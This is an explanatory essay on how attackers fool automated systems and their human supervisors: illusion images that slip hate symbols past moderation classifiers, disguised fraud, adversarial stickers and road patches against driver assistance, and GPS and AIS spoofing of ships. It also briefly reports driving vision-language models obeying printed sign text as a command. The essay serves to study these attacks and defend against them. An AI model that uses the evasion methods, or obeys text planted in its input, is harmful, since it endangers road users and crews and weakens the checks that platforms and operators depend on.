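*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with optical illusions. An image generator produced ordinary scenes, such as forests, in which the light and shapes also formed a slur or a hate symbol. Three members of the research team judged 1,860 images and found the message in 1,571 of them. They saw it immediately in 1,031 and only after blurring or shrinking the image in the other 540. The team then gave the images to six moderation classifiers, three of which appear below. "Plain" means an image that shows the slur or symbol openly.

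| Classifier | Plain slurs detected | Hidden slurs detected | Plain symbols detected | Hidden symbols detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |

Q16 was the best of the six and gives the fairest measure of the attack, because it recognised most of the plain images. SafeSearch missed nearly everything, hidden or not, so its low score is weak evidence about the effect of illusions. Q16 detected only about a quarter of the images whose message people had noticed at once. Nine vision-language models did worse, detecting at most 10.2%.

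The human figures probably overstate how well moderators would do, because the annotators knew that messages might be present and had a list of them, while a moderator working through thousands of posts would have neither advantage. The gap is still wide, and other studies have found it with newer models and harmless words. In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), people read all of the visually altered words, but the best model, GPT-5, read at most 20% of the English ones.

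The weakness depends partly on image resolution. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images with sharply outlined text over softly shaded text. People could read both. At high resolution, six recent commercial models read the outlined text well but almost never read all of the shaded text. When the researchers shrank the images, the models could read the shaded text but no longer the outlined text. A platform could therefore check each image at several sizes. Qu and colleagues also improved detection by blurring images and raising their contrast, though attackers would presumably look for illusions that still escape detection after such processing.

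Human sampling does not depend on anticipating the next trick. If moderators inspect a random share q of the posts that the classifier has passed, and recognise the message in a share d of those they inspect, the chance of catching at least one of n such posts is

1 − (1 − q·d)ⁿ

Suppose moderators sample 1% of posts and recognise 66% of the hidden messages, the share that Qu's annotators saw at once. A single post then has a 0.66% chance of discovery, so sampling rarely catches it. For a campaign of 200 posts, the chance of finding at least one is about 73%. The moderators can then search for similar images and use them to retrain the classifier. Sampling also gives the platform an estimate of how much the classifier misses, which flagged posts alone cannot provide.

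### Defences and the evidence for them

The same arithmetic applies to random audits of payments. A bank that handles 10,000 payments a day and can review 100 might use 20 of those reviews for randomly chosen payments below the threshold. Each of these payments would have a 0.2% chance of review, and in a series of 300 disguised frauds there would be about a 45% chance that a person reviewed at least one. An attacker can't avoid the audit by lowering the score further. However, the bank would review 20 fewer highly suspicious payments, and the audit would hardly deter an attacker who needs only one large theft. Auditing large payments more often would help against that attacker.

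Limiting repeated attempts reduces how much an attacker can learn and steal. The results of Lunghi and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect. With real data and a random forest, about 2,560 of 4,000 attempted frauds succeeded, compared with about 138 of 300. Against the neural network, 264 of 300 attempts succeeded, so a limit meant to stop the attacker from learning would have to be much lower. The bank must also recognise when attempts on different cards or accounts come from the same person. Vaguer refusals would reveal less, but honest customers need to know why the bank turned them down.

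A check through a second channel provides independent evidence. An auditor who sees only the record of a disguised payment may see nothing odd, whereas the account holder will know at once whether they made it. The attacker must not control the second channel. In the thefts that Carminati and colleagues modelled, the criminal had infected the victim's device or stolen the one-time password, so a confirmation on the same device would prove nothing. A phone call to a number the bank has held for years would be better.

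For passports, the equivalent is for the authority to take the photograph itself, so that the applicant cannot submit a morph. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that NIST expects more trustworthy image capture to be part of the long-term solution. It also describes checks that combine several body features, as at Singapore's Changi Airport, and searches of existing passport photographs for a picture that closely matches more than one person. Agencies could also run morph detectors in the background and investigate flagged cases afterwards.

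Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) measured more directly what happens when reviewers judge a case before they see the score. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 86 people compared faces with help from an algorithm that was right in 92.5% of cases. In one condition, its verdict appeared beside the faces. In another, participants answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change.

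| | Verdict beside the faces | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Correct answers when the algorithm was wrong | 72% | 62% |

Answering before seeing the algorithm's verdict made no reliable difference overall, and it made people worse at catching the algorithm's errors. The results suggest two reasons. When the algorithm was wrong, 26% of first answers made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted those participants to look again. The other 74% were right, but participants abandoned 16% of these after seeing the algorithm disagree, which left 62% correct. Each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each condition, and none came from an attack.

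The first answers were valuable, then, but the procedure wasted some of them by letting people abandon their own answers. If a second person had settled the disagreements, as in the procedure that Berger and colleagues tested, all of the 74% would have received a further check. But a second person would help only with cases that reach human review, so an audit or a second channel would still have to catch a fraudster who stays below the threshold.

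## Altered signs and road surfaces in front of supervised vehicles

A disguised payment can avoid human review, but an attack on a self-steering car happens in full view of the driver supervising it. But the catch rate (d) counts only errors that the reviewer corrects in time, and the driver may have only a second or two.

Most of the research concerns cars at Level 2 on the driving automation scale of SAE, an engineering standards body. These cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when the car makes a mistake. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 300 million passenger vehicles with this kind of driver assistance.

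### How a camera frame becomes a turn of the wheel

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes automated lane centring as three steps. A neural network finds the lane lines in each camera frame. Software plots a path midway between them and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. The car then turns the wheel towards that angle, a little at a time. In OpenPilot, the open-source driver-assistance software studied in the paper, the wheel could turn at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second.

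This limit protects the car from a single bad frame. At 45 mph, if one frame made the software command a 90-degree turn, the car would move sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame. An attack therefore has to keep working over many frames, and each wrong turn changes what the camera sees next. Sato and colleagues calculated their pattern with the same kind of optimisation as the attacks on medical images, and simulated the car's movement as they did so. The pattern made the network detect lane lines that bent to one side.

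The result looked to a driver like a dirty road repair. It used only shades of grey, was never brighter than the real lane lines and left them visible, so the driver still had independent evidence of where the lane went.

In sign recognition, a detector finds a sign in the frame and identifies its type, and the car then displays the sign to the driver or, in some models, reacts to it. An attacker can try to hide a real sign or make the system detect one that isn't there. Stickers that hide a stop sign from the detector can look like graffiti and leave the word legible to a person.

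### The early demonstrations

In the best-known experiment, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their model misclassified it as their chosen target sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

That model was a classifier, which only names the sign in a picture. A car must also find the sign in a wider scene, using software called a detector. A reply published the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), disputed that the stickers would work against detectors, but later attacks did mislead them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. *Adversarial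 camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera lens instead of altering the signs.

Researchers at Tencent got a Tesla to follow false lane lines made of white stickers, but only where the road had no real ones. Sato and colleagues tested roads with proper markings and found that false lines drawn over a 12-metre stretch made the car leave its lane in 2.5% of cases, compared with 66% for a dirty patch of the same length. Patches 24 to 36 metres long succeeded at least 97.5% of the time across 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives. The car's movements were simulated, and a patch that size is far harder to put on a road than a few stickers on a sign.

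### Tests on cars people can buy

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the largest test on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 against three published methods of hiding signs with stickers. They had no access to the cars' software, so they developed the stickers on two openly available detectors. The test covered 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, using stop signs and 25 mph signs.

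Only two combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved the stop-sign function of the same car, which missed the altered sign in all three runs. An attacker who happened to choose that car would have had a reliable attack, but no attack worked on the other three cars.

One possible reason is that three of the four cars remember signs. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas a false sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack works at each of n moments with probability p, and the moments are independent, the chances are

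hiding a real sign: pⁿ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and stores any sign it detects, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance will hide it for the whole approach only 35% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each chance will produce one in 65% of approaches. Real camera frames resemble their neighbours, so the rates for a whole approach would usually be closer to the single-frame rates. But Wang and colleagues found that some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less when they accounted for the car's memory of earlier detections.

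But memory can't be the whole explanation. The car that missed the stop signs had a memory for signs, and the car without one resisted every attack. The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. The team drove at 5 mph for safety, and at that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it would take less than four, leaving fewer chances to recognise the sign.

Newer driving systems use vision-language models, which interpret the scene in words as well as choosing an action. The evidence on attacks against them comes mainly from simulators. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares such camera-only systems in the CARLA driving simulator, using patches designed without access to the models' internals. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines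 whether a patch made for one design also works on another, which matters because an attacker rarely knows what system a passing car runs. These models can also process written text, and The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes work in which they treated the words on a printed sign as a command. According to the article, this isn't necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet.

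### How far a car drifts before its driver steers

The car that Sato and colleagues used for their calculations, travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 metres a second) in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, would have 0.735 metres to spare on each side. Their patches pushed it out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average, which is a sideways speed of about 0.82 metres a second.

They compared this with a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 to act on it. But that guidance is about braking in ordinary driving, and people can steer sooner. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) measured steering reactions of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds when a partially automated car left its lane on a bend. They also cite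 an experiment by Shen and colleagues with a sudden crosswind, in which drivers took an average of 0.69 seconds to react when steering by hand and 1.27 seconds when the car was steering.

The table assumes that the car keeps drifting at the same sideways speed until the driver starts to steer.

| Reaction time | Where the figure comes from | Distance travelled | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|---|
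| 0.69 s | Crosswind, steering by hand | 21 m | 0.56 m |
| 1.27 s | Crosswind, car steering | 39 m | 1.04 m |
| 1.74 s | Bend, car steering, upper end of range | 53 m | 1.42 m |
| 2.5 s | California handbook | 76 m | 2.04 m |

Only the driver who reacts as fast as someone already steering starts correcting before the car reaches the lane line. After 2.5 seconds, more than half the car's width is in the next lane.

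This rough example makes some assumptions that favour the attacker. At this speed the car would pass the end of a 36-metre patch after about 1.4 seconds, and the software might then detect the real lane and steer back. The largest drift in the table therefore requires a longer patch, like the 70-metre one Sato and colleagues used to simulate crashes.

The 0.9 seconds is also an average over equal numbers of motorways and local roads, and on local roads the car had to move only 0.285 metres to leave its lane. The average for motorways alone could be longer, but no more than about 1.8 seconds. If it is near that limit, an alert driver, reacting in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, might just be in time. The attack probably takes effect before most drivers can react, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with 2.5 seconds suggests.

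Other studies may underestimate how long drivers would take to react to an attack, because drivers in those studies usually get a warning. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed research on more automated cars, which let the driver do other things until the car asks for help. Across 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond to that request, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In reports from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so the average is a poor guide to how many would react too late.

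A deceived car doesn't detect that it needs help. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term "silent failure" for an error that comes without any alert, which the driver must detect before reacting. Ordinary limitations can also cause silent failures. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drove two Level 2 cars into sharp bends and towards stationary obstacles on a test track, and neither car ever prompted the driver to take over.

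### Watching the road without expecting trouble

Drivers pay less attention once they trust the automation. According to Paula and colleagues, European rules allow systems that let a driver take both hands off the wheel for up to 15 seconds, and a long-term study found that drivers took their hands off more as they grew familiar with the car. Putting the hands back takes about 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels another nine metres.

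In a simulator experiment, 32 people supervised a car that drifted into the oncoming lane on a country bend. The researchers had copied this behaviour from road tests of real systems, in which the instruction to take over appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line. None of the participants kept the car in its lane, even though they were reminded throughout that there was other traffic.

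Many cars now monitor drivers and remind them to look at the road or hold the wheel. This should raise the look rate (v), but looking does not always prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports test-track experiments with 106 drivers who supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. The drivers had apparently expected the car to deal with the object, so they did not realize they needed to act.

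False signs and imaginary obstacles can make a car brake needlessly, and the driver may have to override it. Paula and colleagues tested this with emergency braking for no visible reason. Drivers could cancel it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 participants failed to do so, although half of them had received the kind of explanation found in a car's manual. Pressing the accelerator during an emergency stop goes against most drivers' instincts.

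### Experiments that showed drivers an attack

Researchers have rarely exposed human drivers to an adversarial attack. The closest experiment is in a master's thesis by Aliebrahimi (2022), *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*. Twenty people supervised a simulated Level 2 car as it approached a stop sign with stickers modelled on those of Eykholt and colleagues. The experimenters had programmed the car to ignore the sign, and the participants didn't know the study was about security.

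| | Stopped the car | Did not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the altered sign | 7 | 8 |
| Did not notice | 3 | 2 |

Half the drivers stopped, so v·d in the formula is about 0.5. Noticing the stickers made no clear difference, since three of the five who missed them stopped anyway. This supports the view that people can correct an attack without recognising it as one, because a driver needs only to see a stop sign and a car that isn't slowing down.

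However, the group was very small, and the study had no comparison with a clean sign that the car also ignored, so the stickers may have had no effect on the drivers. Participants may also have over-reported noticing the change, because they chose from a list that included "Physical change of stop sign". Driving through the sign may have seemed harmless because no pedestrians were nearby. In another drive, the instrument panel kept going dark, and 19 of the 20 participants noticed but nobody stopped.

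Surveys suggest that drivers would be less suspicious of a dirty road than of a defaced sign. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people still images of the approach to a patch and asked whether they would take over. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the patch took effect. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same as for a clean road repair. The survey excluded people who wanted to take over on the unaltered road, and still images can't show a car starting to pull to one side.

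Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, surveyed another 100 people, all car owners, who could tell altered signs and roads from normal ones but overestimated how well an AI system would cope, especially with the dirty road. After watching a video of one of the attacks, they generally did not attribute the car's behaviour to an attack, and some explained the dark patch as ice or water. *Human Perception of AI Capabilities in Identifying Malicious Roadway Signs* (2021) likewise reports that drivers overestimated AI's ability to identify a manipulated stop sign. People may assume that a sign they can easily read is easy for the car too.

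Training may help. In a simulator experiment by Petkac (2026), *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, drivers who had practised recognising attacks looked at relevant cues more often and kept better control of the car than drivers given placebo training. However, the trained drivers had learned to expect attacks, and an ordinary driver might not face one until years after a course, if ever.

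### Safeguards that don't wait for the driver

Other systems in the car could act faster than a person, unless the attack has affected them too. Sato and colleagues tested this with a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 28 mph. They fed the effect of a patch directly into the software instead of putting one on the road, and placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

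The lane-departure warning relied on the same lane detection as the steering, so it was not an independent check and did not go off. The collision warning went off in five of the runs, on average only 0.46 seconds before impact, and the emergency brakes never activated. Manufacturers set such brakes cautiously to avoid needless stops, which makes it easier for an attack to succeed.

Chen and colleagues tested a later version of OpenPilot in simulation, introducing errors as large as those patches had caused in earlier work. Emergency braking was dependable only when it had its own sensors. Attacks on the steering were the hardest to counter, though highly alert drivers prevented notably more of those accidents. But the simulated driver always responded to the warning signs, after 2.5 seconds in the standard setting, so the experiment in effect assumed a look rate of 100%, and real drivers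 would probably do worse.

A stored map could provide another check, since a sticker on a sign doesn't change the speed limit recorded in the map. This check would be less useful where roadworks had changed the limit or the lanes, because the camera could then be more accurate than the map.

A different approach is to have the person drive and the computer supervise. De Winter and other researchers, who think people are likely to be inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation, tested a design in which the computer takes control only when an eye tracker detects that the driver is distracted. An altered road surface would have no effect while the driver was attentive, because the software wouldn't be steering. But the driver would lose much of the convenience people buy these systems for.

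### Demonstrations and recorded crashes

Researchers carried out all the attacks described here, working in simulators, on closed roads, or with the cooperation of everyone in the car. There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone using an adversarial pattern to crash a supervised vehicle. Someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler means, such as removing a stop sign, which endanger every driver and not only those whose cars run vulnerable software.

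The crashes on record involve ordinary failures. Li and colleagues describe two from 2022 in which a Level 2 car gave no warning. One car failed to slow for a motorway exit and hit a guardrail, and the other drove into an engineering vehicle at a construction site. Both drivers had relied on the system too much and reacted too late.

An attack that led to a similar crash might go unrecognised. Under a UN regulation revised in 2022, new vehicles will store up to five seconds of data on what their assistance systems were doing before a collision, according to Paula and colleagues. These data could show that the car steered itself out of its lane, but probably not why. To find out, investigators would need the camera images or the patch itself, and a reason to examine a dirty stretch of road.

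## False satellite positions and false ship identities on the bridge

A driver may have only a second or two to correct a car that is acting on false data, but a ship's officers can have half an hour or more. They can also check the satellite position against radar, a depth sounder or the lights on shore. Crews have still followed wrong positions until their ships ran aground, partly because several displays showed the same error and seemed to confirm one another.

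Much of this equipment is conventional automation, not machine learning. A satellite receiver solves equations, and an autopilot applies a fixed control rule. But an officer who steers by the position on the screen is deferring to a machine, and a falsified position works like a planted error.

### How one position reaches several displays

A GPS receiver calculates its position from how long signals from several satellites took to arrive. Someone who transmits imitation signals with slightly different timing can make it calculate a false position. Military signals are unpredictable, which protects them from imitation. When Bhatti and Humphreys (2017) analysed the danger to shipping in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, civil GPS signals were unencrypted, followed a published format and carried no proof of origin.

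The GPS receiver sends the ship's position to the electronic chart, which draws the ship on a map, and to AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position and speed. Radar can find the distance and direction of other objects without GPS, but many radars use GPS to hold the coastline still on the screen and to calculate targets' coordinates. A basic autopilot only holds a compass heading, but the track-keeping system that chooses the heading needs a satellite position, so a false position can turn the ship.

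These displays may agree only because they take their position from the same receiver. If five instruments each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all five would be wrong together about once in ten billion cases, but if they all rely on one receiver with a 1% error rate, they are wrong together once in a hundred.

### Jamming, spoofing and false AIS reports

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise. The receiver loses its position or becomes less accurate, and alarms usually sound. Spoofing gives the receiver a wrong but believable position, possibly without setting off any alarm. Arora (2026), a loss-prevention director at a ship insurer, considers spoofing more hazardous for this reason.

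A ship's AIS report can be false even when its satellite receiver has not been deceived, because ships declare their own details over AIS. Bhatti and Humphreys warn that these data are easy to manipulate. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* describes tankers that broadcast a false location to conceal a transfer of sanctioned oil, and fishing vessels that could do the same to appear outside a protected area. Such broadcasts are mainly meant to deceive authorities on shore, but nearby crews see the false positions too.

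Declared identities are also unreliable. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, a study of worldwide AIS reports, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) had to discard ships with placeholder identification numbers, some with names such as "NATO SHIP". Many of these may result from careless settings rather than deception.

Radar offers a partial check because a real ship normally returns an echo from its true position, whatever it broadcasts, and an invented ship returns none. If only one AIS position doesn't match its echo, that ship's report is probably wrong. If every AIS position is displaced from its echo in the same direction, the officer should suspect their own receiver. These mismatches are harder to interpret when the same interference affects all the ships in an area.

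### The yacht that left its route in 2013

In June 2013, Todd Humphreys's group at the University of Texas at Austin showed that false GPS signals could move a real ship off its route. The captain of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, had invited them aboard. About 30 miles off the Italian coast, two graduate students transmitted the false signals from the upper deck with a briefcase-sized device. According to UT Austin, these signals slowly overpowered the real ones and set off no alarms.

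The false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways, as if in a current. The captain steered against the drift, which kept the yacht on its route on the chart but took the real yacht off it. The apparent drift began at 0.5 metres a second. At the yacht's assumed speed of 15 knots (7.7 metres a second), a heading change of about four degrees cancels a drift of that size, but this small correction takes a ship 200 metres off its route in less than seven minutes. The team then increased the drift to 2 metres a second, which requires a change of about 15 degrees, until the yacht was 700 metres off its route. They then let it run parallel to the route.

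Accounts of what the crew noticed differ. Boat International's *GPS ‘spoofing’ threat to superyachts revealed in experiment* reports that the crew could feel the yacht turn while the chart showed it moving along a fixed line. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* says the course changes were too subtle to detect. Both could be true, since the second stage required a much larger turn than the first.

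The experiment established that an attacker can control a ship through its receiver, which corresponds to s in the formula s(1 − v·d). It provides little evidence about v or d, because the captain and crew knew what was going to happen, the transmitter was on board, and land was out of sight.

Bhatti and Humphreys also tested whether software could have raised the alarm. Their detector compared GPS with dead reckoning, an estimate of position from the last known point, the compass heading and the speed through the water. It ran every 250 seconds, and they tried five starting times. The detector missed the slow stage every time. In the fast stage, it raised the alarm before the danger point for four of the five starting times.

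Dead reckoning can't easily detect a slow attack because nobody knows the current exactly. A real current of 0.5 metres a second carries a ship 1.8 km in an hour, so a false drift of the same size looks normal. In one set of calculations, Bhatti and Humphreys allowed the detector one false alarm a month and found that almost no attack could push a ship into danger unnoticed if it had 7 km of safe water on either side. With 400 metres or less, the worst kind of attack would probably succeed. The method therefore protects ships best in the open ocean, where they have the most room for error.

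### Recent groundings and interference

On 10 May 2025, the 304-metre container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that the tracking company Pole Star Global blamed "GPS jamming", supporting an earlier analysis by Windward, another tracking company. But Pole Star described spoofing, in which fake signals gave the crew a wrong position.

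This explanation rests on the two companies' analysis, not an official investigation. It is plausible because ships in the Red Sea had reported hours of GPS interference the day before. However, AIS records show the position a ship broadcast, not what its officers believed or whether they looked at the radar.

Windward also found that false jumps in ships' positions averaged 6,300 km in early 2025, up from 600 km in the previous quarter. An officer is unlikely to steer by a position that is wrong by thousands of kilometres. If the *MSC Antonia*'s position jumped this way, losing a usable position may have mattered more than believing a false one.

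The Royal Institute of Navigation, a British professional body, published a report on such interference in January 2026. Its announcement, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), mentions at least two collisions and groundings that news media had linked to interference in 2025. The announcement does not name the ships, so it is weak evidence of what caused any particular accident.

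In the institute's survey, 79% of the 271 respondents had experienced interference. The share was over 80% among those who had been in the Persian Gulf, where more than half of the episodes lasted many hours or over a day. In the Baltic, about a third of respondents reported daily interference and another third reported none, probably because they sailed in different parts of it. The announcement refers to 300 captains, but the breakdown in Shipping Telegraph has 271 respondents, of whom 57% were captains.

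Survey respondents also reported problems with satellite receivers (85%), AIS (75%), electronic charts (70%) and radar (51%). These figures cover jamming and spoofing together. People who had suffered interference may have been more willing to answer, and 61% of respondents worked on tankers.

More recent evidence points to the same regions. In April 2026, Arora noted repeated American government warnings of widespread jamming and spoofing in places including the Strait of Hormuz, the Red Sea and the Baltic. Winkel and colleagues looked for spoofing in AIS reports from mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Their software searched for cases where at least two ships' reported positions jumped from the same area to almost the same spot, typically within ten metres. It found recurring patterns in the Baltic, in the Black Sea and near Murmansk. The reported positions of ships around the Israeli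 port of Haifa often jumped to a point near an airport in Jordan.

*Black Sea Spoofing*, from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, describes an earlier incident in which more than 20 ships reported GPS problems over several days. Recovered logs showed positions jumping around the sea and to a nearby Russian airport. Humphreys judged that the evidence pointed strongly to spoofing.

AIS data alone can't prove spoofing. Winkel and colleagues' software also flagged ships around Amsterdam, probably because of faulty data. It looks for sudden jumps, so it would miss a gradual drift like the one in the yacht experiment. Sudden jumps are therefore easier to count than gradual drifts, but a crew is also more likely to notice them.

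### Three wrong positions without an attacker

Official investigations of equipment failures show more clearly how crews respond to a wrong position. None of the three accidents below involved an attacker, as far as investigators could tell.

| Ship | What failed | Warning to the crew | Evidence that could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | GPS antenna cable came apart | Labels on the GPS unit | A separate radio position, a missing buoy, lookouts' reports |
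| *Rosco Poplar*, 2022 | GPS unit, probably its antenna | None until the unit lost its position completely | Radar, lights on the reefs |
| *Marco Polo*, 2023 | GPS receiver's date jumped back to 2004 | Repeated alarms | Radar, a second GPS receiver, depth sounder |

The *Royal Majesty* was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston when it grounded near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The GPS unit had switched to dead reckoning, and the autopilot had stopped correcting for wind and current. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* describes how the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected one and didn't confirm which buoy it was, though it was probably a different one that marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He also took no action when lookouts reported unexpected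 lights and discoloured water ahead.

Officers had been plotting the ship's position by hand, as the captain required, but they took the positions from the GPS, so this apparent check provided no independent evidence. The investigators concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". They also blamed poor training and the design of the bridge system, which didn't compare the GPS with the ship's other position receiver.

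The *Rosco Poplar*, a 225-metre bulk carrier, had three GPS units, but a switch allowed only one at a time to supply the charts, radars and AIS. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024) found that the selected unit began to send wrong positions early in a night passage through the Great Barrier Reef. The error grew to 1.7 km. No alarm sounded because the unit kept reporting the best accuracy it had shown that night.

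Two apparent checks failed because they used the same source as the position being checked. The local pilot, who had guided ships through the passage 1,684 times, believed his portable navigation unit was independent, but it displayed the ship's own GPS position. The second mate checked the position using the distance and direction of a light, but read both from the electronic chart. Neither action counts towards the look rate (v) in the formula, although both would look like diligence in a log. The captain noticed a flashing light moving almost directly ahead and assumed it wasn't the one on the reef. The pilot then saw that another light had turned red, which meant unsafe water, and the ship passed less than 200 metres from the reef.

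The GPS then recovered, and the shore traffic centre's computer raised a grounding alert. The operator saw several strange tracks for the ship, assumed a software error and spent 23 minutes investigating before making contact with the crew. The delay caused no harm because the ship was already moving away. The operator had accepted false positions for more than half an hour, then doubted the system once its positions were correct. The centre had no radar coverage in the area to check the ship's position.

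At 02:00 on 22 October 2023, during a change of watch off southern Sweden, a date fault cut off the *Marco Polo*'s GPS position. The crew received alarms, and the electronic chart switched to dead reckoning. Once the crew had acknowledged the alarms, only a small marking on the chart display showed that it had switched. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the departing officer had seen similar problems before and assumed his replacement knew what to do. The replacement thought only one radar was affected.

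The ferry passed on the wrong side of an island and hit a shoal at 05:13. The captain came to the bridge, saw that the chart showed the ship on its route, and continued. Eleven minutes later the ferry ran firmly aground. When he called the rescue centre an hour after that, the operator could see from AIS that the ship was on a shoal, because AIS was using the second, working receiver. The captain replied that the chart showed water 30 metres deep. He recognised the error only after a second call, when the centre asked him to check his position on a paper chart. By then the crew had felt two long vibrations, found water in the tanks and noticed a suspected oil spill.

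The Swedish investigators attributed the accident to inadequate procedures for navigating after the loss of GPS and named the crew's reliance on a single method as a contributing cause. The Australian investigators also found that the pilot and crew had relied solely on GPS. But accident reports can't show how often crews miss such errors, since an error noticed in time rarely leads to an investigation.

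Spoofing could be harder to notice than these failures. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that the receivers would have no loss of signal to report and that spoofing would affect the main and backup receivers equally. After the accident, the *Marco Polo* got two new receivers that switch over automatically if one fails. The *Rosco Poplar* got new wiring that lets its instruments use different GPS units. Both changes help if a receiver breaks, but not if two working receivers pick up the same false signal.

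### Checks that do not rely on satellites

Near land, radar is the most useful check. An officer can measure the distance to a headland and compare it with the chart, or use parallel indexing, which means drawing a line on the radar screen parallel to the planned route. The echo of a fixed object should move along that line, and if it doesn't, the ship has left its route. The *Rosco Poplar* pilot's company had specified such lines for every leg of the passage, but nobody on the bridge used them.

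Many ships can also lay the radar picture over the electronic chart. Arora calls this one of the most effective ways to detect a false position. Bhatti and Humphreys are less confident, because tides, imprecise charts and measurement errors often make the two pictures disagree even when the GPS position is right. Crews who are used to a poor match may ignore a mismatch caused by a false position. Radar also can't confirm a position when the coast is beyond its range, which is about 20 km or less.

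Visual bearings on two known landmarks give a position without electronics, but they require clear weather, and visibility was below 200 metres when the *Marco Polo* grounded. Depth readings work in fog, but the same depth occurs in many places, so they are better for ruling out a false position than for finding the true one. The *Marco Polo*'s depth sounder could have shown a mismatch with the chart, but it was off until after the second grounding.

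Inertial sensors measure a ship's acceleration and rotation, from which a computer can estimate its movement. Nobody can spoof them by radio, but their small errors accumulate, so they can expose a sudden jump in position more easily than a slow drift.

Backup systems on shore and at sea also cost money, and the cost is hard to justify while satellites work well. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* could have checked the ship's position with Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters, but the US Coast Guard abandoned that system in 2010. Australian authorities had closed four of the five radar stations along the Great Barrier Reef by 2017 because AIS had proved reliable, though the nearest of these would not have reached the *Rosco Poplar*. The heads of three UN agencies have since asked governments to maintain conventional navigation systems as a backup, Marine Link reports.

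### Signals that carry proof of origin

Signal authentication helps a receiver detect spoofing, much as a digital signature protects a medical scan. In one method, the satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short code, adds the code to its message, and publishes the key a little later. The receiver stores the message and checks the code once the key arrives. A forger can't calculate the right code until the key is public, and the receiver rejects any code that arrives after its key. Europe's Galileo system has offered this method on its open civil service since 2025.

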